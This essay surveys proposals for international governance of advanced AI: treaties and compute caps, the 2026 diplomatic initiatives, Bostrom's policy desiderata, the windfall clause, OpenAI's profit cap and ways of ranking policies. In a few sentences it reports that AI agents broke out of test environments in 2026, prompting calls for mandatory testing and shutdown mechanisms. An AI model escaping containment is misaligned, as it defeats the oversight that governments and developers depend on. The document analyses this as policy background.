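North Korea shows the limits of inspection. In 1992 the IAEA found discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had fourteen years of warning and did not prevent the test. Inspection can also serve as cover for espionage. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used a UN inspection team to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, which gave Iraq a legitimate complaint in addition to its excuses for resisting inspection.

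A joint project without a monopoly may increase the danger from a race if it adds a competitor instead of replacing existing ones. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, five teams with full enmity and public information face a 67 percent risk of disaster. The risk rises to 72 percent if a joint project enters as a sixth, equally hostile team, and falls to 61 percent if it replaces two of the existing teams. If it replaces all five, there is no race.

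Such a project also could not copy the 1946 safeguard of spreading uranium plants among countries. A government that seized a plant would need months to use it, but one that seized the weights of a finished model could run them the same day. The project could instead require several countries to approve any use. If three countries had to agree, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of coming under the control of people who would misuse the AI, the chance of this happening to all three would be 1 in 1,000. But if each had an independent 90 percent chance of approving a justified use, all three would approve it only 73 percent of the time. An approval requirement also would not stop an AI that its developers could not control.

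A treaty to halt AI development is less vulnerable to a holdout if its members can restrict the holdout's supply of chips. Suppose a holdout is two years behind the members when they stop. At full speed it catches up in two years, but if the members cut off its chip supply and slow it to a quarter of that speed, it needs eight. This works better against a country that has to import its chips than against China, where Huawei makes its own. Members could also sabotage or attack the holdout's data centres, but that would risk the kind of war the agreement was partly meant to prevent.

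A singleton is the only design that would remove the holdout problem completely. The United States had something like an opportunity to create one between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic weapons. Bertrand Russell argued for a time that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. The American government did not make this threat, which might have failed because the country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946.

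*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage any rival's AI project that seemed about to give the rival control of the world, and that the threat of sabotage could deter them all from trying. Even if an attempt succeeded, everyone else would depend on the winner's good intentions and on its ability to control an AI it had built in a hurry. Deliberately pursuing such control is the worst of the five designs, because it accepts most of the dangers of a race and adds the danger of permanent tyranny.

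### Proposals since 2023

The success of ChatGPT made these designs more prominent. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that governing superintelligence would probably require something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

Later that year, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combined three of the designs. A Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be a secure laboratory under international control. Governments would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, and developers of powerful systems would have to show beforehand that the risk was acceptably low. A companion paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis gives the consortium a monopoly on advanced AI and places a moratorium on its development by everyone else. As in the Baruch Plan of 1946, dangerous work anywhere else would itself break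 the rules. The companion paper deliberately leaves aside whether countries would agree to this, although the Baruch Plan failed because they could not agree.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues). The treaty would prohibit building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

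These limits are very low. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably used about twenty times the maximum computation, so nobody could repeat that training run, although people could keep using existing models. The limit on chips follows from the limit on training, since 16 unregistered H100s would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations at the speed assumed in the table of training runs. The draft also lets members act against any country that tries to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined, even though doing so risks conflict.

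Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately, but that AI progress could make it less effective. They acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist. More than 60 civil society organizations and experts have since called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. No government had adopted the draft by December 2026.

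### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Governments have already made one binding agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. It requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it does not cover national defence or limit what anyone may build.

Interest in catastrophic risk rose sharply in September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments. ABC News reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) that the heads of major AI companies had asked the United Nations to set controls on their own technology. On 21 September, leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model. They also asked UN members to explore creating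 an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would be a forum with some of the functions of an inspectorate. The signatories included Germany, Canada and Singapore, but not the United States or China.

The United States and China reached a separate bilateral agreement during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month. They established a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term both leaders agreed to use, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's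 science and technology director, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Such a channel could still be valuable, because if an AI agent attacked a power grid, each government would need to know quickly whether the other had ordered it. But the channel would not prevent the attack, and without a definition, each side can decide for itself what to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for AI to remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had reached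 a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither side explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It would be very hard to verify, because an inspector who sees an officer press a button cannot tell whether the officer had time to think.

On 9 November a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China are not on the list.

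The Paris Call's commitments vary in strength. Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use. This is the most useful promise in the document, because it covers the period before release, which much national law leaves out. Developers also commit to disclosing known risks, but they promise to support independent evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories only "recognize the value" of better arrangements for reporting incidents to one another and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The text contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacks means of enforcement.

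Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods for verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

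| Initiative in 2026 | Who agreed to it | What it commits them to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Both governments | Talking regularly and setting up the channel |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing specific, since it mostly asks others to act |
| Paris Call, November | 9 countries and 9 companies on the Dutch government's list | Shutdown mechanisms, disclosure of known risks and channels for whistleblowers, with no penalty for failing |
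| Shenzhen understanding, November | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Keeping humans involved in military decisions, by unspecified means |
| Guterres's one-year call, November | Nobody yet | Nothing |

None of these initiatives limits how powerful AI systems may be. Judging by the treaties that Cihon and colleagues studied, a year is also very little time to agree on a framework with real obligations, though a small group of countries could move faster. The UN could build on its Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel, but neither can compel governments to act. The Security Council can, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

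In late 2026 the United States government was the one most openly opposed to global rules, and the country also had most of the computing power. In proposals for international control, by contrast, the holdout is usually a weaker country trying to catch up while the others wait. Other countries could not slow American developers by cutting off their chips, although the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply equipment and components that those developers need. Countries in a framework without the United States could still prepare common tests and train inspectors in case the US government changed its position.

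## Judging policies when values differ, and sharing the gains

Governments, companies and voters want different things from advanced AI, so they may judge the same policy differently. If an assessment defended a single ethical theory and judged every policy by it, people who hold other theories would have little reason to accept the result. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* instead examines how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's views on policy, whatever those views were to begin with. Bostrom and colleagues first wrote the paper in 2016, revised it in 2018 and published it in 2020.

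### Directions instead of a standard

They call this a "vector field" approach. A vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, like a weather map that shows the wind at each place. Here the points are political views, and each arrow shows which way someone with that view should move once AI changes the circumstances.

Their example is economic equality. Let X be the weight a person thinks governments should give to equality today, and let Y be the circumstances superintelligence would bring, such as machines replacing most human labour. In those circumstances, the person should give equality a weight of f<sub>Y</sub>(X), where f<sub>Y</sub> is a rule that turns the old weight into a new one. The simplest rule adds the same amount to everyone's weight. If a libertarian starts at 2, a socialist at 8, and the rule adds 3, they move to 5 and 11. They disagree as much as before, but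 both now give equality more weight. A more complicated rule might change which kinds of inequality people care about, since some could stop mattering in a very rich world.

The method is useful only if many different views move in similar directions. If every ideology needed its own rule, f would be only a lookup table, and people would have to go back to arguing about values. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. If AI gave each of two countries a stronger reason to attack the other, the common pattern would be "attack each other more", but neither country would want both to follow it.

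### The twelve desiderata

A policy desideratum is a property that a policy should have to a greater degree in the circumstances of advanced AI than in ordinary ones. Bostrom and colleagues list twelve but do not claim the list is complete.

| Heading | Desideratum | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence arrives eventually, and people get the benefits soon |
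| Efficiency | AI safety | Developers can make AI behave as intended at a tolerable cost, and they proceed cautiously |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization | Somebody can take drastic measures in time if catastrophe would otherwise follow |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political systems stay orderly and adapt to rapid change |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the gains |
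| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Goals that few people oppose get funding once they cost a tiny share of total resources |
| Allocation | Continuity | Wealth and power do not become needlessly concentrated or reshuffled |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | Nobody mistreats digital minds that can feel |
| Population | Population policy | Coordinated limits on creating new minds prevent mass poverty and protect democracy |
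| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers can handle a situation that breaks old assumptions |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Governments can act worldwide quickly, or slow AI down until they can |
| Process | Adaptability | Laws and norms can change to fit the new circumstances |

The population entries concern computer programs that might have experiences or interests. If such programs could vote, someone could win an election by making a million copies of one. Adaptability matters because AI could undermine existing principles such as consent. If an AI system could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, a person's signature might have to be treated as valid only if they also had an AI adviser.

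### Speed, safety and emergency powers

Bostrom and colleagues would judge a policy partly by how much good work on AI safety it leads to, because the chance that superintelligence would cause extinction may not be very small. The safety methods must also be cheap and fast enough that developers in a race will still use them.

Expeditious progress has two parts. Humanity should eventually develop safe superintelligence and use it to create new wealth, and this should happen soon enough for people now alive to benefit, perhaps by living much longer.

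The goals of speed and safety conflict whenever safety takes time. If safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, about 0.8 percent of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay. Someone who counts only people now alive should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, while someone who gives future generations equal weight should accept it for a far smaller reduction. The two can therefore disagree about whether to wait even if they agree that AI makes both speed and safety matter more than usual.

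Conditional stabilization is an AI policy based on Bostrom's response to a vulnerable world. Under this policy, somebody must be able to establish a singleton, impose intensive surveillance or suppress dangerous research, but should do so only if the world would otherwise destroy itself by failing to coordinate.

That ability conflicts with continuity, because whoever has it could also seize power. Bostrom and colleagues mention the option of favouring paths that give one actor a decisive advantage. But they also want power to remain widely spread because, they argue, most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives.

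### Paying people for risk

The case for universal benefit rests on risk externalities, the risks that AI development imposes on people outside it. Bostrom and colleagues generalize this case into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for being exposed to a risk, whether or not the harm occurs. Such compensation matters most where liability fails because the victims would be dead or the culprit bankrupt.

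Compensating everyone in advance for the risk would be unaffordable. If a life is worth $1 million, a 1 percent risk of extinction costs each person $10,000, or $77 trillion for everyone alive in 2019, which is nearly a year of world output. The practical alternative is to promise people a share of the gains if things go well. Such a promise is still not consent, and the girl in Azerbaijan might reasonably prefer not to take the gamble. Bostrom and colleagues also caution that charging innovators for the risks they create without rewarding them for benefits to others could discourage useful experiments.

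The gains could be large enough to make generosity cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how big the world economy would have to be for 5 percent of it to give everybody $40,000 a year:

- 7.6 billion people × $40,000 = $304 trillion a year
- $304 trillion ÷ 0.05 = about $6 quadrillion

That is about 75 times nominal world GDP in 2017, which was $81 trillion, or nearly 50 times after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Reaching it would take about six doublings, or 210 years if output per person kept doubling roughly every 35 years, as it did over the past century. Robin Hanson has argued that once human-level machine intelligence arrives in the form of simulated brains, the economy might double every year or even every month. In 2017, by contrast, 5 percent of world GDP would have given each person about $530.

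This arithmetic leads to the idea of epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a tiny positive quantity. In a sufficiently rich world, whether the owners of AI give away 1 percent or 10 percent matters less than whether they give anything at all. For example, a government that cares slightly about animals may allow factory farming while the alternatives are expensive and discourage it once they cost almost nothing, but a government that doesn't care at all will never discourage it.

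### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a firm's advance promise to give away a share of extremely large profits from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which received some funding from OpenAI, sets out how one might operate. Dafoe and Flynn worked on both this paper and the desiderata that such a clause would help to satisfy.

The payments work like income tax brackets, except that they depend on a firm's pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the world economy's total output. O'Keefe and colleagues treat 1 percent as the point where a windfall begins, which in 2019 would have meant profits of about $880 billion. The table applies their illustrative brackets to their example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

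| Profits as a share of world product | Share the firm gives away | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm gives away just under 10 percent of its profits. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under these brackets, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached the 20 percent bracket.

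The payment is enormous by the standards of charity but small as compensation for a risk to everyone, because it comes to only $49 per person per year when divided among ten billion people. A single firm would have to earn more than 16 percent of gross world product to fund the $40,000 income, and O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any firm earning more than 10 percent.

The brackets are also designed for a single winning firm. A firm earning 4.5 percent of gross world product would give away 0.71 percent of gross world product, but five firms earning 0.9 percent each would together give away only 0.04 percent. This is a serious gap in the design because several companies are at a similar level as of late 2026.

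### Why a company could sign

Directors of an American company must act in its interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, still allows directors to promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Courts there usually defer to directors' business judgment, but they require gifts to be reasonable and use the federal limit on tax-deductible donations, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide.

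The argument is that a court should look at the promise's expected cost on the day the firm signs. Suppose a firm in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. If it discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, the promise's expected cost at signing is $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Stock options are similar. The options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the whole company at $100 million, eventually earned him over $5.3 billion.

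In return, the firm might find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers and to avoid punitive taxes or nationalization. There is a precedent in the history of the first atomic bombs. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made such large profits that it feared a political backlash, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

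The legal argument weakens as a windfall gets closer. If the firm had a 25 percent chance of owing the same sum in ten years, the expected cost would be about $425 billion, which few boards could defend as a reasonable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive.

### Evasion, enforcement and cheap promises

A firm that owes hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong reason to move its profits elsewhere. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Selling the AI to a firm that hasn't signed would not help much, because the sale price counts as profit. If the clause took half of all profits and the AI was worth $8 trillion, shareholders would keep $4 trillion by holding on to it but only $3 trillion by selling it for $6 trillion. This argument works when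 the AI's value is already obvious, but a firm could still sell a promising method early and cheaply, or its researchers could leave to start a company that never signed.

Enforcement is harder, since any firm that owed a large payment would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. It could outspend its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit. They concede that a contract can't guarantee that the rule of law will survive.

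The promise may also be empty, because a company that never expects a windfall gains goodwill by signing and gives up almost nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing is, if anything, evidence that a firm's managers do not expect a windfall soon. They reply that American courts readily enforce pledges to charities, and that small payments would start well before large ones, making it harder for the firm to claim later that it never meant to be bound. They also argue that the promise would reassure the public even if it never paid out. This last argument is weak, because critics of corporate ethics pledges complain about exactly this kind of reassurance without payment.

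Investors may also prefer firms that have not signed the clause, which would put more public-spirited developers at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying in shares that rank behind those of new investors. They say the clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid bad incentives.

Some critics would rather have governments tax the windfall. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, and notes a concern that taxes may be inadequate if a few laboratories monopolize the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues welcome taxes but point out that a national tax mostly benefits that nation's citizens, while the clause could pay people anywhere. A shorter version, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), suggests excusing a firm whose combined tax and clause payments exceed a reasonable limit.

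The clause would do little to slow a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team model, transferring 10 percent of the winner's gains, roughly the share in the worked example, would lower the risk of disaster from 42 to 38 percent, and only if the losing team received all of it.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI adopted a simpler version of the idea in 2019, when it created a for-profit company under the control of its nonprofit. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The company expected lower caps in later rounds, but according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, it negotiated them with each investor. Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits".

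OpenAI removed the cap before any windfall triggered it. The removal was part of a restructuring that also reopened the possibility of selling shares to the public, according to The Information. The restructuring took effect in October 2025. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's new stake at about $130 billion, with more shares to follow if the company reached a certain valuation. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27 percent stake was worth around $135 billion, which implies that the nonprofit held about 26 percent.

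Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how successful the company becomes. Let C be the most that capped investors and employees could have received in total, and R the total return. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received R − C once R exceeded C. With ordinary shares it receives 0.26R, ignoring the possible extra shares. The two amounts are equal when R is about 1.35 times C, and above that the nonprofit would have received more under the cap.

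| Total return | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to C | 0% | 26% |
| 1.35 × C | 26% | 26% |
| 10 × C | 90% | 26% |

The nonprofit therefore gave up most of an extreme windfall in exchange for money it is much more likely to get, and may get early enough to spend on safety. For the scenario that worried O'Keefe and colleagues, the new arrangement is much worse than the old one. It also shows that a company's promise to its own parent is weak, so a windfall clause would need an independent recipient with the right to sue.

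### Open global investment

Companies could share the gains from AI by letting more people own stock in them, instead of giving profits away. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a system in which one or more companies develop AGI and people all over the world can buy shares. The host government sets safety rules and promises not to confiscate the company. Foreign governments can also invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold the view with great conviction.

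Bostrom's main argument is a comparison between global share ownership and a nationalized American project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone owns the same) to 1 (one person owns everything). Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, which makes it slightly more equal by this measure.

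The comparison is fair within limits, but both figures are close to the maximum. People who cannot afford shares get nothing directly, including most of the people universal benefit is meant to compensate. Bostrom replies that charities, pension funds and governments could invest on their behalf, that states would tax the profits, and that the realistic alternatives are worse. Open investment does much better on continuity because it relies on familiar property law and largely preserves the existing distribution of wealth.

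It might also make a race less intense. If two rival teams each owned 20 percent of the other, the risk in the same model would fall from 42 to 33 percent. That assumes the teams are competing for money. Dividends would do little to reassure a government that fears depending on a foreign power for its defence, and Bostrom accepts that America's rivals would keep their own projects for now. He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several, although this could matter more for safety than who owns the shares.

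### Is the method neutral, and does it settle anything?

The vector field approach is not entirely neutral. Continuity, one of its twelve desiderata, appeals most to people who already have something to lose. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone in the world swapped places with someone chosen at random, the poor would gain on average at the expense of the elite. Another desideratum, expeditious progress, assumes that humanity should eventually build superintelligence, so anyone who wants a permanent ban must reject it.

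Even in the equality example, the same change could make one person care more about equality and another care less. Suppose AI makes the economy 75 times larger and everyone receives $40,000 a year. A person who cares about equality because poverty is terrible may now care less about it, since nobody is poor. Another person, who objects to the gap between rich and poor, may care more, because the richest could own whole industries while everyone else lives on an allowance. A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the 2018 version, raised a similar doubt, suggesting that the same facts may matter in only loosely related ways to someone who thinks in terms of material consumption and someone who thinks in terms of dignity and relationships.

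According to the summary, the recommendations are reasonable and simple, but those on allocation and process would suit any technological revolution. This is a fair point about how special the circumstances are, but it doesn't make the advice wrong.

The list can be used to choose between options when one is better on some desiderata and no worse on the rest. For example, people with very different politics can agree that a plan that gives bystanders 0.1 percent of an immense fortune is better than an otherwise identical plan that gives them nothing. Though modest, this test would rule out many plans.

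Most real choices involve a trade-off, and the method gives the direction in which policy should move on each goal without an agreed weight for each. OpenAI's restructuring gave its nonprofit more money to spend before AGI arrives and a smaller share of any windfall afterwards. This may be better for AI safety, but it is worse for universal benefit. Judging the change overall means deciding how much of one goal to give up for the other, which depends on values the method was designed to leave open. Bostrom and colleagues left concrete proposals to later work and expected them to differ depending on who would carry them out.

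## How the proposals were compared

The vector field approach does not show which of several reasonable proposals to try first. Governments and donors have limited money and attention, so other writers compared sets of proposals and tried to work out which deserved the effort.

### Surveys of the options

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy made the most thorough early comparison in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). They sorted what society could do into five groups and gave a verdict on each:

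- do nothing: this makes sense only for someone confident that AGI is very remote, that it is harmless, that no useful work is possible yet, or that human extinction wouldn't matter
- integrate AI into society through laws and markets: this may work for a while, but laws and markets restrain people because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else, and a powerful AI might be
- regulate research: worth supporting, though hard to enforce worldwide, and mass surveillance would be ethically troubling and unpopular
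- enhance people so that they can keep up: possibly useful in the long run, but the technology may arrive after AGI, and enhanced people could be dangerous too
- relinquish the technology: not viable, because nobody has ever permanently given up a technology with so many uses

The argument against relinquishment, or giving up AI permanently, is weaker against a pause of a few years, since biologists briefly paused recombinant DNA research in the 1970s.

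*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) argues that most of the solutions in that survey are local, meaning that they make one AI system safe. A laboratory could control its own system perfectly without reducing the risk from a careless laboratory elsewhere. A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth, and the paper sorts possible global solutions by how many advanced AI systems would exist under each.

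| Group | How it would protect the world | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Governments ban, restrict or delay advanced AI | Enforcement would take something close to a world government |
| One AI | The first very powerful system prevents all others | Stopping another country's project could be an act of war |
| Many AIs | The systems watch and balance one another | They might fight, or one might come to dominate |
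| Humans inside AI | People merge with AI or form part of it | The technology is far off, and a system that no longer needs people could replace it |

They also rank outcomes for humanity on five levels: a single survivor, a surviving group, a world without advanced AI, a world much like the present one but with AI's benefits, and a world better than anyone can now imagine. They accept only the last three, but they reject a world without advanced AI as a policy because it would sacrifice too much good and the pressure to build AI is too strong.

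They also consider an "AI Nanny", Ben Goertzel's idea of a system somewhat smarter than people that would watch the whole world and hold back more dangerous AI. They think countries cooperate too little to build one. They favour options such as networks of specialized AI tools without goals of their own, cheap pre-trained systems with limited abilities, and safety methods that companies would sell as a service, like antivirus software.

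This ranking is not very convincing. Turchin and colleagues expect several of their favourites to grow into an "AI police" that stops rogue systems everywhere. A market could spread the tools without a treaty, but authorizing their use to police other countries would still require much the same cooperation as the AI Nanny. Their view of the politics was more accurate. In 2019 they thought governments would accept a strong international agency only after a spectacular accident. When AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, leaders of twenty countries started asking for mandatory testing, though no agency has followed.

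### Three rules for choosing

Neither survey uses numbers. People who wanted a more systematic ranking usually began with expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products.

Bostrom's alternative, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He presents it as a rule of thumb. It differs from maximin, which chooses the action with the best worst case. No action can completely rule out extinction, so the worst case is always the same, and Bostrom argues that maximin would therefore have everyone live as if extinction were imminent.

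Expected value and maxipok can favour different policies. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 10 percent to 9 percent, and a testing rule that causes no delay would cut it to 9.5 percent. Maxipok favours the delay. But the delay lowers the risk by only half a percentage point more than the testing rule does, and it could lead to the deaths of the 0.8 percent of people whom safe superintelligence might have saved that year. Someone calculating expected value for people now alive should therefore prefer the testing rule.

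The third approach, common among donors in the effective altruism movement, rates a problem by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar would increase those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar.

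AI risk scored very high on neglectedness in 2019. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) cites estimates that spending on it was between $9 million and $20 million, so another $1 million would have increased spending by 5 to 11 percent. If every 10 percent increase solved 1 percent of the problem, the extra $1 million would have solved 0.5 to 1.1 percent of it. Under the same assumption, an extra $1 million in a field with a budget of $1 billion would have solved 0.01 percent of that field's problem.

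This method works better for choosing between problems than for choosing between policies for the same problem. It also makes it easy to forget that a policy can do harm, because people rarely consider that tractability can be negative.

### A ranking that depends on a guess

Suppose a government has time to pass only one AI law. An incident-reporting law would certainly produce 30 units of benefit. A strict licensing law has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units, but it may backfire and do 100 units of harm, for instance by driving development to a country with lower standards. If the chance of backfiring is p, the expected benefit of licensing is 40 − 100p units.

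| Guessed chance that licensing backfires | Value of licensing | Value of incident reporting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40 | 30 | Licensing |
| 5% | 35 | 30 | Licensing |
| 10% | 30 | 30 | Equal |
| 20% | 20 | 30 | Incident reporting |

The ranking flips at 10 percent, and nobody has data that could distinguish a 5 percent chance of backfiring from a 20 percent chance.

Donors faced this problem in practice. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Around the end of 2020, Luke Muehlhauser admitted in its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it was difficult to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk or might give an advantage to less careful countries. Faster AI progress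 might make politics less hostile by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time for safety work.

Muehlhauser calls this "sign uncertainty", because people do not know whether the effect is positive or negative. His example is a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of good, which is worth 40 units. Adding a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm halves that to 20. A donor willing to fund many projects that achieve nothing should therefore be much warier of projects that might make things worse. Open Philanthropy mostly funded training for new people, advice to governments and companies, and research into which goals were worth pursuing. It backed particular goals only once it thought they would help.

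This was a reasonable response, but the caution will have achieved little if advanced AI arrives before researchers settle which goals are good.

### The objection to expected value

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a broader criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the most influential approach to studying existential risk, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", mixes the study of extinction with a moral outlook that few people share. They also say it relies on vague definitions, leaves out much of what other fields know about assessing risk, and leads to dangerous recommendations. They want researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the analysis of how it might happen, include people with other backgrounds and values, and make policy recommendations through more democratic processes.

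Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives shows why expected value worries critics like these. With that many lives at stake, a surveillance system that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives in expectation, so it could seem worth building even if it killed several million people. The one-in-a-billion figure would be a guess, and it could come from the people who wanted the system.

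One reply is that precautions against AI don't need such numbers. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 77 million expected lives among the people alive in 2019, without counting anyone in the future. Another is that a government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide whether to act, so it relies on an unstated guess, which others can't challenge as they could a written estimate of 5 percent.

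Both replies are sound arguments against rejecting expected value entirely, but they do not justify calculations that multiply a tiny, unsupported probability by an astronomical benefit. They also do not settle who should make the guess. If one small group supplies both the values and the probabilities, outsiders have good reason to want a say before anyone acts on the result, especially when the proposed remedy is mass surveillance.

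### Twelve ideas in 2023

By April 2023 Muehlhauser was willing to name goals. He wrote that much had changed and that recent advances in AI had led many people to ask him for policy ideas. He also cited a survey in which half of the experts who responded saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, proposes that the United States should:

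- control exports of the most capable models, require security features on advanced chips, track those chips, and license both large clusters of them and the development of frontier models
- require developers to protect models from theft and test them, with some of the testing done by independent auditors
- fund particular kinds of research on alignment and on defensive information security
- allow narrow cooperation on safety under antitrust law, require reports of some incidents, and clarify developers' liability
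- create ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly, such as a power switch with no network connection

He warned that any of the twelve proposals could do more harm than good, and that nobody had worked them out in enough detail for immediate use. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without shares or pay.

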